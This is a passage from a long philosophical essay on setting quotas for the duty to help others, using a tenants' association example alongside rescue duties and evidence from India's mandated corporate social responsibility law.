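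The objection is persuasive when the extra work is small. The six active helpers can fairly complain about the extra two and a half hours a month, but their complaint is against the defaulters, and the residents have done nothing to deserve losing help. But if the arrangement went on for years, the defaulters would have permanently shifted their duty onto others.

The association could therefore ask the six to do ten errands each this month and record that the defaulters owe them five each. Next month, the defaulters could do all 60 errands, ten each, while the others rest. Everyone would then have done ten errands in two months, which is a fair share, and the residents would not have had to wait for the helpers to settle their dispute. If the defaulters don't come back, the association will have to find new helpers or reduce what it promises the residents.

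A shorter window makes it easier to replace defaulters in time. If each helper must do five errands in a calendar month, at most one a day, someone who has done nothing by day 25 can still comply. If each must help on one day in any six, the association knows by the end of day 6 that six helpers have defaulted. By then, 12 needs have arisen on average, and the active helpers have met six. If each of them then works one day in three, they can meet the 48 needs that arise over the next 24 days. Even if the first six unmet needs have lapsed, the residents get help with 54 of their 60 needs, instead of the 30 that the active helpers would meet by doing five errands each.

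### The rule that would do the most good

An association that expects some helpers to default can allow for this when it sets the quota. Hooker's rule-consequentialism provides a way to do so. Under this theory, acts are right or wrong according to a set of rules. The rules are selected by considering what would happen if people generally internalised them, so that the rules shaped their motives as well as their beliefs.

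The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 90 percent as an example of the share of people we might assume have internalised the rules. Ninety percent of twelve helpers is 10.8, so each would need to do about 5.6 acts to cover all 60 needs. If we assume that only half of the helpers accept the rule, the quota rises to ten. The encyclopedia also raises the question of what to do if different levels of acceptance favour different rules, and the building is a simple case of this. If the association sets the quota at 5.6 and half the helpers default, the others will meet only about 33 of the 60 needs.

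Hooker also takes into account how hard it is to teach rules and get people to internalise them. This gets harder as rules become more numerous, complicated or demanding. This is a good reason to prefer "two days a week" to a formula that gives each helper 5.6 acts in 30 days, even if the formula matches the residents' needs more closely.

He also gives reasons not to decide every case from scratch. People often lack the information they need, take too long to get it, and underestimate harm to others when they stand to gain. In one of his examples, someone spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking. Similarly, a helper who debated every morning whether an errand was the best use of their time could spend longer deciding than doing the errand. They might also decide too often in their own favour.

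A rule that people break most of the time could still produce more help than one they usually obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility by comparing a demanding rule that people obey 30 percent of the time with an easier one that they obey 80 percent of the time. If the demanding rule requires fifteen acts in 30 days and the easier one requires five, they produce 4.5 and four acts respectively. The demanding rule is better if only help matters, but helpers would break it most of the time, which may make them take the association's other rules less seriously. To choose between the two, the association would have to predict how people will react to each, and a small error could reverse the result.

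Hooker thinks that any very specific limit on sacrifice would probably be too inflexible, so he does not use his method to produce a number and accepts that "significant" is vague. Anyone who uses rule-consequentialism to justify exact values of k and W therefore goes further than he does. But he is looking for a rule to govern everyone's whole life, whereas a tenants' association needs one for a single building and can change it if it works badly.

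### Is any exact number arbitrary?

A helper might accept all this and still object that there is no morally important difference between 104 days of help a year and 103. Woollard discusses a similar problem about when a disaster is bad enough to justify breaking a moral rule. In a puzzle she takes from Leonard Kahn, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. John should clearly lie, but we can reduce the number of victims one at a time and ask whether lying becomes wrong below some exact number.

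Kahn thinks rule-consequentialism provides a definite answer. Woollard doubts it, because people would find a rule with a sharp boundary very hard to internalise. They would have to see a massive moral difference between two cases that differ by one victim, but none when the next victim is removed. She compares this to a rule that pain matters differently on Tuesdays, which people couldn't take seriously without an explanation of what is special about Tuesdays. She concludes that some cases have no definite answer, and that in these a person may deserve no blame but should still feel a certain kind of regret.

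The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have written about projects with no exact point of failure, and helping people seems to be one of them. Someone writing a book can take one evening off without ruining the project, but if she takes every evening off she will never finish. Ana, like Scrooge, may fail to help enough even though no single errand would have made the difference. If so, a rule that counts the missed errand on day 12 as a breach does not match any boundary in the original duty.

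A defender of quotas can grant this and still want an exact number. Woollard's own example is the 70 mph speed limit on British motorways. A clear limit helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes sanctions fairer, even though nobody thinks that 70 is safe and 71 is dangerous. She thinks a sharp boundary would be less useful in the torture case, because few people regularly face such choices and need a clear rule to restrain them or ensure that others treat them consistently.

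Helping in the building is much more like driving. The choice arises every day, the helpers are often tempted to put off helping, and each can fairly expect the auditor to hold everyone to the same standard. Woollard doesn't discuss quotas for helping, but her reasons for accepting a speed limit also support a fixed quota here. They fit best with what she says about the duty to contribute regularly to an ongoing need, which she separates from the duty to make large sacrifices in a crisis.

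On this defence, the number is a convention. Moral reasons may rule out a quota of zero days in seven, because the residents would get no help, and a quota of seven, because the helper would get no day off. They may also leave two, three and four days equally defensible. The association still has to choose one, since a helper who works to a quota of two and an auditor who checks for three will disagree every week. Once it has chosen three, a helper who privately decides that two is enough lets the others down, even though the association could reasonably have chosen two.

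The convention can only settle what moral reasons leave open. If the residents need help every other day, a vote by the helpers for one day a month doesn't make that enough. The convention also doesn't turn a tiny shortfall into a serious wrong. Woollard is unsure whether people draw a sharp moral distinction between 70 and 71 miles per hour. The association can record every shortfall as a breach but respond in proportion. It can ask a helper who falls one day short once to run an extra errand, and do something more serious about one who disappears for a month.

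### Who sets the number, and how to revise it

Helpers know how long errands take, and residents know how long they can wait. But helpers gain from a low quota and residents from a high one, so neither group should decide alone. Residents could propose the longest acceptable wait, helpers could propose the most hours they can give, and the association could then look for a quota within both limits.

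If residents can wait four days and each helper offers four hours a month, a helper who covers one resident alone has to make about 7.5 half-hour visits in 30 days and has time for eight. If residents can wait only three days, the helper has to make ten visits, and no quota can meet the resident's need within the time the helper offers. The association then has to find another helper for that resident, ask the current one for more time, or tell the resident that some help will come too late.

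When Ana decides by herself how much to help, no association sets her quota. She can choose a number, but if she can change it whenever she likes, putting off help becomes a way to help fewer times. On the sixth day of a week in which she hasn't helped, she could lower her quota from two to zero and still meet it. She could guard against this by telling a friend her number and promising to change it only for windows that haven't begun.

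An association could adopt the same rule. If it raises the quota from two days in seven to three, starting on day 101, every window that begins before day 101 keeps the old quota. The last of these ends on day 106. The first window with the new quota runs from day 101 to day 107. The helper therefore always has a quota to meet, and no window's quota changes after the window has begun.

The association should also decide in advance when to review the quota and what evidence to use. If needs keep going unmet although every helper meets the quota, the quota is too low, the window is too long, or the building has too few helpers. If most helpers fall short every month, the quota may be too demanding, or the helpers may never have accepted it. Extra help is a poor reason to raise the quota, because helpers who saw it rise whenever they exceeded it would soon learn to do only the minimum.

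## Emergencies that arrive after the quota is met

However carefully an association chooses k and W, its quota can still permit a helper to ignore an emergency. Suppose the helper in the apartment building must help on two days in any seven, and this week they helped on Monday and Tuesday. On Thursday they walk past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. Nobody else is near, and wading in would ruin their shoes and take an hour. The helper remembers that Thursday is a free day and walks on, and the auditor will find no breach.

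The case supports an argument against the quota.

1. The quota is the helper's whole duty to help others.
2. The helper has already met the quota for the window that ends today.
3. So they have no duty to help anyone else today.
4. But they have a duty to rescue the child.

The third claim follows from the first two and contradicts the fourth. The second is a matter of counting, and almost nobody would give up the fourth, which Schroeder treats as common ground. So the first claim must be false. Raising the quota wouldn't make it true, because even someone required to help every day could meet the day's quota by carrying up one bag of shopping at nine in the morning and then ignore the child at ten.

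### The same objection to limits on sacrifice

In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) makes this objection to theories that limit how much a person must sacrifice in total. In his example, Alice has already reached the limit when she meets a drowning child whom she could save by getting her clothes muddy. Under such a theory, she could ignore the child and still count as beneficent. He aims the objection at Murphy, Hooker and Cullity, whose views could each help to set a quota.

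Hooker argues against Murphy's fair shares with a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A hundred people are drowning, and Mel and 99 others are standing beside a hundred life-preservers. The other 99 won't throw any. Mel's fair share is a single throw, but it is hard to believe that she may stop after one. Hooker admits that his own limit on the duty to help can sound mean, but he sees no other way to keep morality from demanding far too much.

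Cullity replies that a person can save the child and deduct the cost from next month's donation. Noggle objects that this assumes she still has donations to make. She may have finished, perhaps by giving a large inheritance to UNICEF or by working for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years.

Cullity's reply works better for the helper, because with a weekly quota there is always a later week from which to deduct the rescue. But the deduction only makes the rescue less burdensome and doesn't give the helper a duty to attempt it. If they skip an errand next week to make up for the rescue, a resident goes without that help.

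### A duty of rescue beside the quota

The obvious solution is to have two rules. The quota covers ordinary help, and a separate duty requires the helper to rescue anyone in an emergency whom they can save without unreasonable sacrifice, regardless of how much the helper has already done that week.

The duty of rescue is also checkable in principle, because each emergency has its own deadline. Once the child has drowned, nothing the helper does later can undo the refusal. In practice, the auditor has no list of emergencies to check, since a helper who walks past a pond alone leaves no record of it.

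Philosophers explain in different ways why rescue should be compulsory when so much other help is optional. Igneski's dissertation *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) argues that morality requires both rescue and help for people in need, but that only rescue is a perfect duty. The difference may be how much the situation leaves open. A donor to famine relief can choose whom to help, when and how much, while the helper at the pond must save this child now and do whatever it takes to get her out. If this is why rescue is compulsory, the errands on Monday and Tuesday do not affect the duty to save her.

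Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, looks instead at the attitude a refusal would express. She imagines driving home on a secluded road, hurrying to get to dinner and the theatre, when she sees an elderly man unconscious at the wheel of a car that has left the road. She clearly has to stop. Now suppose she has already stopped for three such cars that day and is hungry and tired. Hill's reading of Kant might seem to let her say "I've saved enough lives today" and drive home, but Stohr thinks that would surely be wrong.

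Her solution is to divide beneficence into a wide duty to help others achieve their ends and a narrow duty not to be indifferent to them. People don't always have to help, but they must when helping is the only way to avoid being indifferent. Someone who does plenty of charity work can turn down another committee to practise the clarinet without being indifferent to anyone. It is much harder to drive past the unconscious man without being indifferent to him. However, an auditor can't observe indifference, so a rule based on this idea would have to list situations in which a refusal would almost certainly show it.

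Noggle keeps a single duty, to make the welfare of others one of the central projects of one's life. He compares it to the project of an imagined climber, Edmund, who wants to climb six tall mountains. Edmund has climbed three, at considerable sacrifice, when he sees a billionaire's lost necklace at the bottom of a shallow pond. The reward would more than pay for his next expedition. If he won't wade in to get it, we would hardly believe he still cares about the mountains. Similarly, someone who won't wade in to save a child can't be truly committed to other people's welfare, however much she has done before. Noggle calls such chances "golden opportunities" and says taking them can be virtually obligatory.

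He doesn't want any sharp line between required and optional help, because someone could always reach the line and then ignore the child. The two-rule repair draws a line only for errands and similar help, so a helper who has reached it still has to save the child.

### When the ponds never empty

A duty of rescue seems easy to accept because emergencies are rare. In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), Timmerman imagines a life in which they happen daily. Hackers are taking 200 dollars from Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will stop only when she goes to the bank in person. On her way there she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child. Each rescue takes five minutes and so costs her 200 dollars. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children drown. This happens every day for the rest of her life.

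Timmerman argues against Peter Singer's principle that it is wrong not to prevent something bad when you can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important. Under this principle, Lisa would have to go on rescuing children until she had little left but basic necessities, and she could never rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks she may stop early on at least one day in the next 80 years, for instance to go to the theatre, and one such exception is enough to refute the principle. He is still inclined to think that she must save a great many children.

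In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, Portmore removes the bank and the hackers. The ponds are near where you live, work and play, each rescue costs 200 dollars, and another child immediately replaces any who drowns or is saved. He calls saving a lone child a golden opportunity, and saving any given child here only a favourable one. A person must take enough favourable opportunities but need not take them all.

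Suppose the pond near the apartment building is like this, and the duty of rescue has no limit. At five minutes each, the helper could save 96 children in an eight-hour day, at a cost of 19,200 dollars. The helper would soon be bankrupt, and nobody in the building would get a letter read. So the duty of rescue, which was meant to fix the quota, also needs a limit over time, like the one the quota sets on ordinary help.

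The accounts of rescue differ about this case. If a rescue is compulsory because the situation leaves nothing open, the hundredth child seems to have as strong a claim as the first, and any limit must come from the burden on the rescuer. If it is compulsory because the opportunity is golden, the duty weakens as such opportunities become common. Stohr's account also seems to allow a stopping point, since a person who has saved 95 children and stops to eat need not be indifferent to the next one. But Stohr thinks three rescues are too few to excuse the driver, and the idea of indifference doesn't determine how many would be enough.

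### Does each child still have a claim?

Someone who agrees with Singer will reply that the child in the last pond is in the same danger as a child alone in a park, and that her life doesn't become worth less than 200 dollars because other children are drowning nearby. The Philosophers' Magazine similarly compares a single emergency at a pond with an unceasing worldwide one, and observes that both seem to trigger the same sort of duty to save lives.

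Timmerman answers that people judging the case of the lone child assume that such events almost never happen, so their judgement doesn't commit them to a lifetime of repeated sacrifices. He accepts that this won't convince impartial consequentialists, who think we must always do what is best for everyone overall. He replies that anyone who distrusts intuitions about Lisa would also have to distrust the intuition about the lone child.

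That last reply is too quick. One could reasonably trust the judgement about the lone child more, because nearly everyone shares it and it doesn't require us to imagine such a strange life. But Timmerman is right that a duty to save one child at a cost of 200 dollars doesn't imply a duty to keep paying 200 dollars without end. Each child can have a strong claim to rescue even if Lisa may sometimes refuse. If she goes to the theatre, she should still regard the deaths that evening as a terrible loss rather than decide that those children were none of her business.

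The two cases also suggest what a limit should count. It seems monstrous to refuse the lone child because of two errands, but not to stop after a long series of rescues. An association could therefore limit the cost of rescues separately, so that errands never use up the allowance. Let $c$ be the cost of a rescue on day $t$, and let $r_i$ be what the helper's other rescues cost them on day $i$. The helper must carry out the rescue if

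$$c \le M \quad\text{and}\quad c+\sum_{i=t-V+1}^{t} r_i \le C,$$

where $M$ is the most that any one rescue may require and $C$ is the most that rescues may require in any $V$ days. With $M = 500$ dollars, $C = 2{,}000$ dollars and $V = 30$ days, the helper must save ten of the children at 200 dollars each and may then stop until the earliest costs are 30 days old.

This is another sliding window, but it sets a maximum on what a person must do instead of a minimum. It also works better than a lifetime limit in Noggle's case of a person who spent twenty years with Médecins Sans Frontières. Her earlier sacrifices have left the window, so she must save the child she meets in retirement. But sacrifices shouldn't always expire. Noggle also describes a firefighter whose injuries in a rescue permanently deprive her of much that makes life good, and it would be unfair to stop counting those injuries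 after 30 days.

Any limit still allows someone who has reached it to let a child die. That is a serious drawback of the proposal, though far fewer people would reach this limit than would meet a quota of two errands a week.

### How much a rescuer must give up

To choose $M$, an association has to decide how much it can demand for one rescue. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) defend a principle they call Moderate. It requires a person to prevent something very bad from happening to someone else if she can do so with a sacrifice that is moderate relative to what is at stake for the other person. They think a bystander should probably give up a finger to save a child's life, but not a leg.

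The principle also applies to money. In one case, Bob overhears his neighbours discussing their dying son, whose treatment they cannot afford. Bob could pay for it with a click of his mouse, but this would use up most of his retirement savings. Barry and Øverland think he is allowed to refuse. They contrast this with Peter Unger's case, in which Bob has put most of his savings into a Bugatti and can save a child only by diverting a runaway trolley into the car. Here they agree that Bob must sacrifice the car.

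They explain the difference partly by saying that Bob took an undue risk by keeping his savings in a car. This isn't fully convincing, since a foolish investment doesn't obviously give a stranger's child a claim to it. Another possible difference is that only Bob can divert the trolley, while anyone with enough money could pay for the neighbours' treatment. Barry and Øverland point out that Singer and Unger can't use this explanation, because they deny that it matters morally whether a victim depends on one particular person.

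Compensation can raise the limit. In another of their cases, Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it onto his new house, in which he has invested most of his savings. They think he has to do this only if he can expect others to share the loss. An association that wants helpers to take on more than moderate costs should therefore promise to repay them. It could also repay smaller costs and leave them out of the total counted towards $C$. If it replaced a helper's shoes after every rescue, the helper would reach the limit much later.

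Barry and Øverland add that demands should stay moderate because people would otherwise avoid the scenes of accidents and anyone who might need their help. This is the same avoidance as in the back-stairs problem, but with more at stake.

A helper also shouldn't be able to escape the duty by waiting until the rescue becomes too burdensome. Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, imagine that Bill can save a child in a river by throwing her a float. He would lose 1 unit of well-being, and he is required to give up as many as 10 to save her. He does nothing. Further downstream the water is rough, and he would lose 15 units by saving her. On a simple proposal, he must now bear up to the original 10 plus the 9 he could have been asked for and didn't give, which makes 19, so he has to go in.

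They think this addition is too crude. Among other problems, it adds nothing if the first rescue would have required the full 10, although Bill's refusal should still make some difference. They still hold that his earlier failure requires him to do more now, because he is partly responsible for her danger. In the building, a helper who ignored a lost child on the riverbank couldn't later appeal to $M$ as though they had just arrived.

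### Recognising an emergency

Without a definition of "emergency", a resident could call every errand one, and a helper could claim that nothing was. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* provides much of what a definition needs in its analysis of the general duty to assist. On its account, the duty requires an important unmet interest, someone with a good enough chance of meeting it, and a burden that isn't too great. The chance can be smaller when more is at stake. The duty is stronger for a person who could help with as little burden as anyone else.

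A rule-writer could add urgency and treat a situation as an emergency when:

- someone is likely to die or suffer serious, lasting harm;
- the harm will happen before anyone can arrange ordinary help;
- the helper has a reasonable chance of preventing it; and
- nobody better placed is about to act.

Carrying shopping upstairs fails the first test, but fetching insulin for a resident who has run out may pass all four. The helper must judge by what they can reasonably know at the time, so an auditor shouldn't blame them for responding to a false alarm.

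The last test refers to what other people are about to do, because of cases like Mel's. If a neighbour who swims better is already wading in, the helper should probably leave the rescue to her, particularly if the helper might injure the child. If 99 neighbours could help but are standing still, the test is met.

Rarity shouldn't be on the list. A child who falls into the pond is in just as much danger if another fell in the day before, and the limit $C$ already protects the helper from endless rescues. Frequent emergencies are a reason for the tenants' association to fence the pond and hang up a lifebelt, which it can usually do and Lisa can't.

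### Whether a rescue counts towards the quota

Suppose the helper saves the child on Thursday and then asks the auditor to record a day of help. Whether the rescue counts depends on the purpose of the quota. If the association chose two days in seven because residents need regular visits, the rescue shouldn't count, since it doesn't fetch anyone's prescription. If Ana set herself the same quota as her share of helping people in general, it should count, because the child is a person in need, just as her neighbours are. If the quota comes from a limit on total sacrifice, it depends on how much she sacrificed to save the child.

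A rescue may leave the helper cold, injured or badly shaken, and the association could separately excuse them for as long as they need to recover. The length of the rest should depend on their condition, not on how much good they did. If time off were proportional to the good done, saving one life could excuse a helper for years, even if the rescue was easy.

Monday is day 1. The helper runs errands on days 1 and 2, meets the child on day 4 and otherwise helps only on forced days. The table shows how each rule affects the helper, assuming that they save the child under every rule that requires it. In the last row, the association excuses days 5 and 6, and the auditor deletes those days from the log.

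| Rule | Must they save the child? | Next two forced days |
|---|---|---|
| Quota only | no | 8 and 9 |
| Quota and duty of rescue; the rescue doesn't count | yes | 8 and 9 |
| Quota and duty of rescue; the rescue counts | yes | 9 and 11 |
| Quota and duty of rescue; the rescue doesn't count, but earns two days' rest | yes | 10 and 11 |

Counting the rescue toward the quota only postpones the helper's next errand by one day and the one after that by two. If the quota applied to calendar weeks, with no credit carried forward, counting the rescue would change nothing, because the helper had already met that week's quota before reaching the pond.

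Whether a rescue counts toward the quota matters more when it comes before the quota is met. Suppose the helper had run errands only on Monday. Counting the rescue would let them stay at home on Sunday, when they would otherwise have to help, and a resident who was waiting for help would have to wait longer. So for a caretaker whose job is to help the residents, the better rule is to leave the rescue out of the quota, repay its costs and excuse any days needed for recovery.

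## What people and institutions do when helping has a quota

Religions, professional bodies and governments have set numerical quotas for duties to help. These quotas differ in what counts toward them, how often they fall due and what happens to someone who misses them. Some of the most detailed evidence on their effects comes from India, where since 2014 a law has required large companies to spend a share of their profits on social causes.

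### Quotas already in use

The Mishnah, an early code of rabbinic law, lists acts of kindness among the duties that have no fixed measure (Peah 1:1). Other religious duties have a set amount. Best Lawyers' *A Tradition of Volunteering* mentions the tithe, a tenth of what a person's work produces, and zakat, under which many Muslims must give 2.5 percent of their wealth to the poor every year. The zakat year is lunar, about eleven days shorter than a solar year. Both quotas are percentages, so a rich person owes more than a poor one. But a retired merchant with savings and no income would owe only zakat.

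Under the American Bar Association's model rule, reproduced in NCCU's *ABA Model Rule 6.1*, each lawyer should "aspire" to at least 50 hours of free legal work a year, with a substantial majority of those hours going to people of limited means or to organisations that mainly serve them. The model rules are not binding by themselves, as Above the Law's *Very Few Lawyers Are Doing Ethically Required 50 Annual Hours* (2020) explains, but each state has its own enforceable rules of legal ethics, most with a similar aspiration. Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 6.1 Voluntary Pro Bono Publico Service* uses the same wording, including the 50 hours.

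Massachusetts asks lawyers for 25 hours. The commentary in its *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 6.1* explains that the state left out the national model rule's provision on service to non-profit organisations because its number of hours is lower. Massachusetts lawyers therefore have less choice about whom they serve. Lawyers following the model rule would still give more hours to poor clients, since a majority of 50 hours is more than 25.

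Florida's rule sets a quota of 20 pro bono hours a year and lets a lawyer who does more carry the extra hours forward for up to two years. A lawyer who fails to report her hours commits a disciplinary offence, so one who has done very little must still report it. New York makes 50 hours a condition of admission to the bar. An applicant who falls short can't join, but she has to meet the quota only once. American law, by contrast, requires private charitable foundations to make a minimum payout every year.

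India has the most elaborate rule, which covers corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's spending on causes such as education, health and the environment. According to lawx.in's *Section 135 of The Companies Act, 2013*, the rule applies to any company that in the previous financial year had a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, a turnover of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. Each year, such a company must spend at least 2 percent of its average net profit over the three preceding years on CSR.

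The spending window is a fixed year, but the amount is based on the previous three years, a period that slides forward each year. A company with profits of 60, 30 and 90 million rupees in the last three years averaged 60 million, so it owes 1.2 million this year, even if it makes a loss this year. It can work out the figure before the year begins.

Since January 2021, a company that spends more than it owes has been able to count the excess toward its duty in later years. A company that spends too little must move the unspent money to one of the funds the law lists within six months of the end of the year. If the money belongs to a continuing project, the company instead puts it in a special bank account and has three more years to spend it. The company therefore still owes the money it didn't spend, but if it misses the deadline, it can lose most of its freedom to choose who benefits.

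A company that doesn't transfer the money faces a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. This is harsh for a small shortfall, but the cap makes it mild for a large one. A company that fails to transfer 100 million rupees pays a penalty of only a tenth of that sum.

Under the original law, a company that spent less than 2 percent could still comply by explaining why. Most of the evidence on the law's effects comes from the years before this option was removed.

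### Companies below and above two percent

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compares what large companies spent on social responsibility in the year before the law took effect and in its first year. Few Indian companies had to disclose this spending before the law, but the securities regulator already required the 100 largest to do so. Of these, 55 had complete figures and no losses in either year. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) covers a longer period. Tantri's summary of that study, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023), gives the averages.

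| Study | Period compared | Companies that had spent under 2% of profit | Companies that had spent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharmapala and Khanna | one year before, one year after | 0.8% → 1.5% | 2.7% → 2.2% |
| Rajgopal and Tantri | five years before, five years after | 0.7% → 2.2% | 10.8% → 3.6% |

Both studies found that low spenders gave more and high spenders gave less. In Dharmapala and Khanna's sample, the 45 low spenders raised their total from 14.1 to 22.6 billion rupees, while the ten high spenders cut theirs from 16.4 to 13 billion. Those ten companies had been giving more than half of the money, so their cuts offset 40 percent of the increase.

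The same risk exists in a building where a few neighbours do most of the helping. If eight neighbours each help one day a week and four each help four days, they give 24 days of help in total. If a quota of two days leads all twelve to help on exactly two, the total is still 24, but the four most practised helpers do half as much as before.

Some of this convergence might have happened without a law, because a company that spends unusually much in one year will often spend less in the next. To test for this, Dharmapala and Khanna divided the 45 low spenders at 1 percent, which was close to the average for the whole sample. If companies had only been drifting back towards the average, those between 1 and 2 percent should have cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. A large group of companies also clustered at 2 percent in the law's first year, some after raising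 their spending and others after cutting it.

This is good evidence that the law led companies to move their giving toward the figure it set. It is weaker evidence of how much generous companies cut their giving, because the data include only ten such companies and the law covered every large company, leaving none for comparison.

Rajgopal and Tantri compared high spenders that the law covered with high spenders that were too small for it. Spending by the covered companies fell by two-thirds, from 10.8 to 3.6 percent of profit, but Tantri's chart shows that uncovered companies also cut their spending sharply, so much of the fall would probably have happened without the law. Relative to the uncovered companies, the covered ones cut their spending by about 30 percent of its earlier average. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a brief on the same research,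 puts the cut at 33 percent. Another Columbia Business School article reports 67 percent from an earlier working paper, which matches the fall before correcting for the cuts by uncovered companies.

So a cut of roughly a third is the better estimate, but it is also uncertain. The law applies to companies based on their size, and smaller companies may have changed their spending for reasons that didn't affect larger ones.

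The sources also disagree about whether total CSR spending rose or fell. According to the Columbia brief, the law reduced it, but Tantri reports an 82 percent increase, and Dharmapala and Khanna's 55 companies spent about 16 percent more in the first year. An overall increase seems much more likely, since the brief's figure of 33 percent covers only the former high spenders and doesn't support a claim about the total.

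Part of any measured increase may be better reporting. Dharmapala and Khanna also studied nearly 4,000 companies of all sizes and found that the law raised the share with any recorded CSR spending by about 33 percentage points. They treated a missing figure as zero, so a company that had already been giving would look like a new giver if it began to report its spending only when the law required disclosure.

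### Falling short and explaining why

The quota led low spenders to spend more, but most still fell short of it. *Beyond disclosure*, a study of Indian companies' social and environmental ratings, found that 87 percent of low spenders raised their CSR spending after the law but only 29 percent reached 2 percent of profit. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still below 2 percent, according to an auditor's count that Columbia Business School cites.

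Dharmapala and Khanna read the reports of 53 large companies and found that about a third had spent the full 2 percent. Nearly all the others explained why they hadn't, but the explanations were short and often unconvincing. Companies wrote that the requirement was new, or that they had too little time to find good causes. Several promised to make up the shortfall in future years.

That promise is like Ana's "later", and a rule that accepts any explanation allows it despite the deadline. The duty to transfer unspent money, which was introduced afterward, largely removes this problem because the company must now hand over the money whatever its reasons for not spending it. No study described here measures how companies have behaved under the stricter rule.

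It is also unclear whether companies leave their giving until the last moment, because annual accounts record how much a company spent in the year but not how much of that it spent in the final week of March. A tenants' association with a daily log could see such a delay immediately.

Even the weak Indian rule had more force than a bare aspiration, because a board had to publish its figure or its excuse. The American lawyers' rule is a rough contrast, since very few lawyers do their 50 hours, according to a headline in the trade publication Above the Law. That is thin evidence, and lawyers differ from companies in many ways. Still, an association that wants people to take a quota seriously without fining anyone could start by asking them to report.

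### Why generous givers might give less

A company that was already spending 4 percent could have ignored a minimum of 2. Why would it cut back?

One answer is that the company had been spending to build a reputation. Dharmapala and Khanna imagine a good company that spends 4 percent to stand out from bad ones that spend nothing. Once the law makes the others spend 2 percent, the good company might have to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly. If that costs too much, it may spend only 2 percent.

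The advertising budgets of former high spenders support the explanation, though one could object that 4 percent is still visibly more than 2, particularly when every company has to publish its figure. Tantri reports that these companies increased their advertising by about 25 percent, and that the increase was about as large as the cut in their CSR spending. They seem to have used advertising to buy some of the goodwill that voluntary giving used to bring. The Columbia brief quotes an executive who remembers charitable giving as a way to build a reputation but says that "now it's just about legal compliance".

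The number itself may also have influenced people, since they can take a legal minimum to be the normal or proper amount. Dharmapala and Khanna mention a 1993 American tax rule that limited the deduction for an executive's pay to $1 million, unless the pay depended on performance. Some companies that had been paying less then raised salaries to $1 million, although nobody had recommended that figure as a salary.

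Paperwork is another possible explanation. Tantri suggests that a company may find it hard to divide one project into the part that meets the quota and the part that exceeds it, in which case the cost of compliance grows with everything the company gives. The law seems to have imposed costs beyond the spending itself. When the government first announced a compulsory version in August 2010, the value of affected companies fell by 2.6 to 3.3 percent compared with similar companies just outside the law. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate, in what they call a rather rough exercise, that a company's value would have fallen by about one percent even if it went on to spend nothing on CSR.

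Finally, managers may have lost some of their wish to do good for its own sake. Rajgopal and Tantri raised this possibility in the title of their working paper, which asked whether mandated CSR reduces "intrinsic motivation". The abstract of the published article refers instead to the lost value of giving as a signal. The two explanations are hard to separate using company accounts, because managers would give less whether they had stopped caring or had stopped gaining a reputation from giving. The increase in advertising fits the loss of reputation better.

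Each explanation suggests a different remedy for the tenants' association. If neighbours help partly because others appreciate it, the association should keep thanking those who exceed the quota. If they think two days is the proper amount, it could describe the quota as a minimum and mention that many people do more. If they dislike the paperwork, it could stop requiring a log once they meet the quota. And if a quota makes volunteers feel like employees, the association could apply it only to the paid caretaker.

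People who have lived under a quota may remain less willing to help after it ends. Studies of companies under India's law cannot settle this because the law is still in force, but a change to it might. PRS Legislative Research's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would raise the profit threshold from 50 to 100 million rupees. If it passes, companies with profits between those figures will no longer owe anything, unless their net worth or turnover is high enough to keep them covered. Researchers could compare the released companies with similar ones that the law never covered. If the released companies gave less, this would suggest that the quota had weakened their willingness to give, whereas if they gave more, they may have formed a habit of giving under it.

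The bill would also let the government exempt classes of companies that meet conditions it chooses later. PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026) records the committee's objection that the bill gives no guidance on those conditions and delegates too much power. This worry resembles the one about Ana changing her own number on the sixth day of the week, except that here a minister would have the power to lower the quota.

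### Whether the extra money did any good

*Beyond disclosure* examines whether the extra spending benefited anyone, using scores from Sustainalytics, an agency that rates companies on their environmental and social conduct. It compares Indian companies with similar companies elsewhere, in a sample of 238 companies from 32 countries between 2010 and 2018. After the law took effect, the Indian companies' ratings improved relative to the others, on measures of results as well as measures of policies and promises. The improvement was clearest on social matters.

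Low spenders improved substantially if they increased their spending, but much less if they sent the money to political causes or family trusts. The law also requires most covered companies to set up a committee of directors to plan the spending. Ratings rose strongly only where that committee was largely independent and had relevant expertise. In the sample, 43 percent of companies had a committee with none of the three marks of quality that the researchers looked for.

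This is the best evidence here that a compulsory quota can produce real help. But the companies that complied most seriously chose to do so, and they may have been improving for other reasons. A rating is also only an indirect measure of whether the spending helped people, such as the children in a school that a company paid for. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that compulsory giving never helps, and it suggests that how a company spends matters as well as how much.

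### Raising the count without helping more

A person who wants to meet a quota cheaply has several options, and the right defence depends on the unit.

The simplest trick is to split one act of help into two. Ruth comes home on Monday with two bags of shopping. The helper carries one upstairs that day and leaves the other in the lobby until Tuesday. The log then shows two days of help, although Ruth got help with only one errand and half of it came late. The trick doesn't work if the quota is set in money or hours, because splitting the help doesn't change the total. Two gifts of 500 rupees, for example, add up to the same as one gift of 1,000. An association that counts days could require the helper to finish an errand on the day they start it, unless the resident asks for a delay.

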